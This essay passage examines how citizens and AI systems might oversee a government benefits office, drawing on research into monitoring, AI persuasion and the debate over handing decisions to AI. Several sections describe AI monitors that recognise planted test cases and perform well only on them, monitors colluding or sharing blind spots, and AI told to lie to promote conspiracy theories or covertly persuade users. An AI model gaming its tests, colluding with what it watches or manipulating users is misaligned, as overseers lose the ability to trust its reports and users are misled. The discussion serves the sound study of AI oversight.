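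Shares also carry votes, which could give the public some of the leverage that Alaska's dividend does not, depending on who casts them. When the American government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. Norway's fund decides its own votes and publishes them before shareholder meetings. A public AI fund could let a citizens' panel decide how to vote on questions such as independent safety audits. If ministers cast the votes, they might be reluctant to impose rules that lowered the value of the government's shares.

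### When citizens can watch but not correct

Hammond saw that people who noticed a raid on the fund would also need a way to stop it. He joined a campaign to require a public vote before legislators could cut dividends or spend the fund's earnings, according to a document published by the Alaska Legislature. The campaign failed to get that requirement into the constitution. As a result, Alaskans could see in 2016 that their dividend had halved, but they had to wait two years to punish the governor.

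Citizens chosen by lot can have real authority. In 2018 Michigan's voters amended the state constitution so that the legislature would no longer draw electoral districts. Officials chose a commission of 13 people at random from more than 9,000 applicants, with places for supporters of both main parties and for independents. The members received a salary, spent months learning the subject and holding hearings, and drew maps that politicians could not veto. Federal judges later rejected several Detroit districts because race had played too large a part in their design, and the commission had to redraw them.

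A citizens' panel for the benefits office could have similar authority. It could question staff, inspect refused claims with an auditor's help, and suspend the software until a judge had reviewed it. A minister would then have to persuade the panel, even if the government did not need the members' taxes or labour.

The panel's power would still depend on other people obeying the law. Michigan's legislators can't abolish the commission without another public vote, so it is better protected than East Belgium's council, which rests on an ordinary law. But Kuwait's constitution also provided for an elected assembly, and the emir suspended those provisions. If a minister ignored an order to suspend the software, the panel would need a court to enforce the order and staff willing to switch the system off.

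## Could AI systems do the watching for people?

Before a citizens' panel could suspend the benefits software, someone would have to find the wrongful refusals among millions of decisions. AI could do much of that searching, both for the panel and on behalf of journalists, opposition parties and claimants. A society might then watch its government closely even if few people gave it much thought. But people would depend on an AI that also needs oversight, and someone would still have to correct the wrongful decisions it found.

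### What cheap attention could do

In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) argues that AI could shift power towards citizens by making knowledge easier to get. An AI agent could check a politician's claim against the evidence, and against what the politician said last year, almost as soon as the speech ended. Politicians who expected this might make fewer dubious claims. AI could also track how they spend public money and which private businesses they have an interest in, which takes far more time than most people can spare.

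If an AI assistant made checking quicker, people would have less reason to stay rationally ignorant. In the earlier example, a woman who cared a little about other people gained $10 from reading the parties' plans for the benefits office, but the reading took $20 worth of her time. If an assistant reduced that to $1 worth of her time, she would have good reason to ask it about the plans.

AI could also find harms too small for anyone to report, such as a $3 underpayment, because each claimant's assistant could recalculate her payment every month. If an AI could check a claim for two cents, an audit body with access to the records could check all 10 million for $200,000, instead of the $200 million it would cost by hand. Human checkers also lose concentration when errors are rare, while software can apply the same test to every claim.

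### Rosie and the chatbots

The clearest working example began in 2016, when Brazilian activists launched *Operação Serenata de Amor*, a project to examine the expenses that members of parliament claimed from public funds. Page describes how its software, Rosie, flagged suspicious claims and the project published the results. Rosie left people far fewer claims to check, but they still had to find out whether a strange restaurant bill had an innocent explanation, and the activists could not force anyone to repay the money.

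More recent trials mostly concern what people learn from AI. Page cites an experiment with around 3,000 participants in which people who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true information from false. They improved about as much as people who used an ordinary internet search, so AI's advantage may be convenience more than accuracy. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot that helps voters compare parties. Users tended to agree that they understood the political landscape better afterwards, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. But these ratings were self-reported, and people who already used chatbots daily were more than twice as likely to report a larger gain as those who rarely or never did.

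People already take political questions to AI, mostly for practical help. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 89.5% of users' requests in political conversations were for help with finding information, writing or working through documents. Much of this involved the paperwork that public programmes require of citizens. That is encouraging for a claimant who wants to challenge the refusal of her own claim, but it is weaker evidence that she would ask how the office treats everyone else. None of these trials measured whether officials behaved any differently.

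### Machines that imitate citizens

Easier participation could also weaken the citizens it is supposed to help. The political scientist David Altman (2026) argues this in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* about laws that citizens propose and vote on. Drafting such a law used to require lawyers, and getting it on the ballot required an organisation that could collect hundreds of thousands of signatures. AI can draft the text, find the people most likely to sign, and write a different message for every voter. Altman imagines a European country in 2029 where a campaign with hidden backers invents mothers, retired soldiers and unemployed workers to argue for mass deportations, and the measure passes with 58% of the vote.

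He expects the main winners to be wealthy interest groups, which are "best positioned to simulate the people". Unions and community groups need time to meet and agree, so a machine-run campaign can finish before they start. He also warns that AI summaries of complicated laws create a "mirage of public understanding", in which voters feel informed but miss the trade-offs.

Complaints to a benefits office could suffer in the same way, though Altman does not discuss AI watchdogs. An official who receives 10,000 letters today can assume that many people care, because each letter took somebody time. If AI assistants wrote the letters for free, they might come from a single lobby group, or from people who never read them. The official might then have another AI answer them all. Citizens could also leave the watching to their assistants, as some Javanese villagers may have left it to the auditors,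 and lose the habit of doing it together.

Much of this is prediction, and Altman's main example is fictional. He also sees good uses for AI, and he wants publicly funded tools that let civic groups check claims and analyse laws, independent audits of the AI that campaigns and governments use, and a waiting period for public debate before a vote. Page and Altman agree on much of what AI can do, but Page's hopeful scenario depends on ordinary citizens getting assistants that serve them. *Leveraging AI for Democracy* (2024), a report from the National Endowment for Democracy, warns that commercial AI tools "are not optimized for civic purposes". Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, adds that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern public deliberation that relies on AI.

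### Who monitors the monitor?

Suppose an audit body uses an AI to watch the benefits software, and month after month the AI reports no errors. The software may be working well, or the AI may be missing the errors. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, offers a way to tell which is true.

Rahman's 2010 draft begins with Ann, who owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check every night that the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him extra for reporting a mismatch, he can report one without looking. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to look. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. He has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

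In a second example, Robinson monitors a worker called Friday. The owner usually tells Friday to work but occasionally tells him in secret to be idle, and Robinson earns a reward only if his report matches the instruction. Suppose monitoring takes Robinson effort worth 1 and 95% of Friday's instructions are to work. Under Rahman's formula, the owner pays about 1.05 for a correct report of work and 20 for a correct report of idleness.

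| What Robinson does | Average pay | Cost of effort | What he gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors and reports truthfully | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Always reports work without looking | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always reports idleness without looking | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Robinson gains the same from all three, so slightly higher rewards would make him monitor. His average pay stays at 2 however rare the tests are, because the reward for spotting idleness rises as the tests become rarer. With one test in a thousand, that reward would be 1,000. Sentinel tasks for human checkers use the same principle, as do American police investigators who have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers hand them in.

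Auditors could test an AI watcher by adding invented cases to those it reads, each showing a claimant whom the software had wrongly refused. People would still have to decide which errors to plant, know the right answers, keep the tests secret, and retrain or replace the AI when it failed. They would also have to make the invented cases realistic, because an AI that recognised them could do well on the tests and badly on real cases. This takes practised skill, which people may lose once machines do the work.

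Rewards are harder to apply to software than to Robinson. An AI doesn't need a wage, but its developers can train it on the results, and an audit body can tie the supplier's fee to them. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on AI agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

It also matters who runs the tests. Rahman points out that Robinson would be a bad monitor if he owned the firm, because he would pay Friday's wages himself and would gain by not verifying work that Friday had done. A benefits office that ran its own AI watcher would have a similar conflict, since it would have to repay people for every wrongful refusal it confirmed.

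The scheme can also fail if Friday tells Robinson what his instructions were. Adding more monitors may not help. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, models a line of guardians who each monitor another, have no ethical motives and can make corrupt deals with their neighbours. If there is any limit on rewards and punishments, his answer to "who will guard the guardians?" is "no one". A row of AI systems checking one another would therefore need someone, human or machine, who cared about the result and could not be bribed.

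### Watchers with the same blind spots

AI systems can fail together without colluding. Suppose three AI watchers each miss 5% of wrongful refusals. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one wrongful refusal in 8,000. If they make identical mistakes, they will all miss one in 20, so the second and third watchers add nothing.

Real systems seem closer to the second case than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 a perfect match. Among human forecasters it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.77, averaging three equally good forecasts reduces the squared error by only about 15%, compared with more than 50% at 0.2.

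These were older models, and forecasting isn't the same as auditing benefit claims, but better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. A better watcher would miss fewer refusals, but a growing share of those it missed would also be missed by other AI systems, perhaps including the one that made the decision.

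An audit body could buy its monitoring AI from a different developer than the one that supplied the benefits software, which should help somewhat. It could also have people check a random sample by hand, since people are less likely to make the same mistakes as the AI systems.

### Whose assistant is it?

A watcher is of little use if the party it watches controls it. Suppose the benefits office offers every claimant a free assistant that explains decisions politely and accurately but never mentions the right to appeal. Many claimants would find it helpful. Page's hopeful scenario depends on agents serving the individual user and on AI companies having little central influence over what those agents tell people. Kolt treats this as a problem of loyalty, which the law has long dealt with among human agents, and notes that an agent often knows things its user doesn't.

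Users can't be expected to notice disloyalty by themselves. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the AI to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, and people who heard it argue for the theory reported more trust in AI than those who heard it argue against it.

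The same experiments suggest a partial remedy. Telling the AI to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories, and correcting people afterwards reversed the effect on their beliefs. But whoever controls the assistant also controls that instruction, and an assistant can still mislead people by leaving out facts.

A loyal assistant also depends on what the government discloses. In Australia, a department withheld the legal advice that undermined Robodebt, even from the Ombudsman, so an AI that read every public document about the scheme would not have found it.

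Governments could use the same technology to watch the citizens who oversee them. Page writes that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for 16 million people, roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. AI could follow every citizen without that workforce. He cites a study of Chinese government purchases, which found that local unrest increased demand for facial recognition. A citizen who told an AI assistant her suspicions about a minister would be at risk if the government could read the conversation.

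### Can an assistant change what its user thinks?

AI can be very persuasive when people argue with it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI with world championship debaters, professional canvassers and others in 18,978 conversations. AI persuaded people more reliably, mainly because it could supply a lot of information quickly. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on both political behaviour and opinions.

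Yet Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of such large effects outside studies. A field experiment suggests one reason. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Kalla and colleagues randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

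| | Change in standard deviations | Change on a yes-or-no question about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Kalla and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. This is good evidence against the fear that an ordinary assistant could quietly reshape its users' politics within a couple of months. But if one company supplied most voters' assistants, a shift of one percentage point could still decide a close election.

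But an assistant that watched the government would have more influence than the covert chatbot, because politics would come up every day and users would ask for its judgement. It could affect their views just by choosing which of 50 possible problems to mention. People may also resist persuasion by an AI less than they would persuasion by a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which everyone talked to an AI but some thought it was human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more. A short warning beforehand may help, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

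### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument is that refusing to let AI decide becomes irrational or even unethical once it is demonstrably better than people at preventing deaths. Mills quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as having said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over". Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

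Meta's top AI leader, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to the Newsweek report *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Amodei also accused rivals, in Mills's follow-up report, of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks. These executives all sell competing products,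 so their statements are weak evidence of what their companies will do.

Amodei's distinction is useful here, but oversight includes both tasks, such as recalculating ten million benefit payments, and parts of governing, such as deciding that the rules are unjust or that the minister must leave office.

### Judging and acting

An AI can compare decisions with a rule, but someone has to decide whether the rule is wrong. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an AI that checked decisions against the law as the highest court then read it would have approved many of the demands that parents repay a whole year's benefit. It could also have reported that families were losing their homes over missing receipts. But people would still have had to decide whether that was an injustice or an acceptable consequence of preventing fraud, and for a long time most legislators considered it acceptable.

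An AI might have judged better than those legislators. It could also predict what citizens would think of a rule, perhaps more accurately than a poll. But if people left such judgements to AI and stopped forming their own, the choices developers made in training it would increasingly determine what counted as a wrong. Without independent views to compare with the AI's, citizens also couldn't notice that its standards had moved away from theirs.

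Detecting a wrong doesn't give anyone the power to end it. Robodebt ran for years even though government lawyers had identified its flaw before it began. Faster detection would have helped only if somebody could have made the departments respond. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* criticises plans for public consultation that would not bind AI companies, on the grounds that real democracy "involves actors struggling over power and resources".

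An AI assistant could draft a claimant's appeal, find a thousand others with the same complaint and prepare their case overnight. The claimants would still need a judge whom the minister couldn't remove and officials willing to carry out the ruling. If the minister ignored the ruling, the assistant could tell every voter by morning, but that would matter only if voters could still vote the government out.
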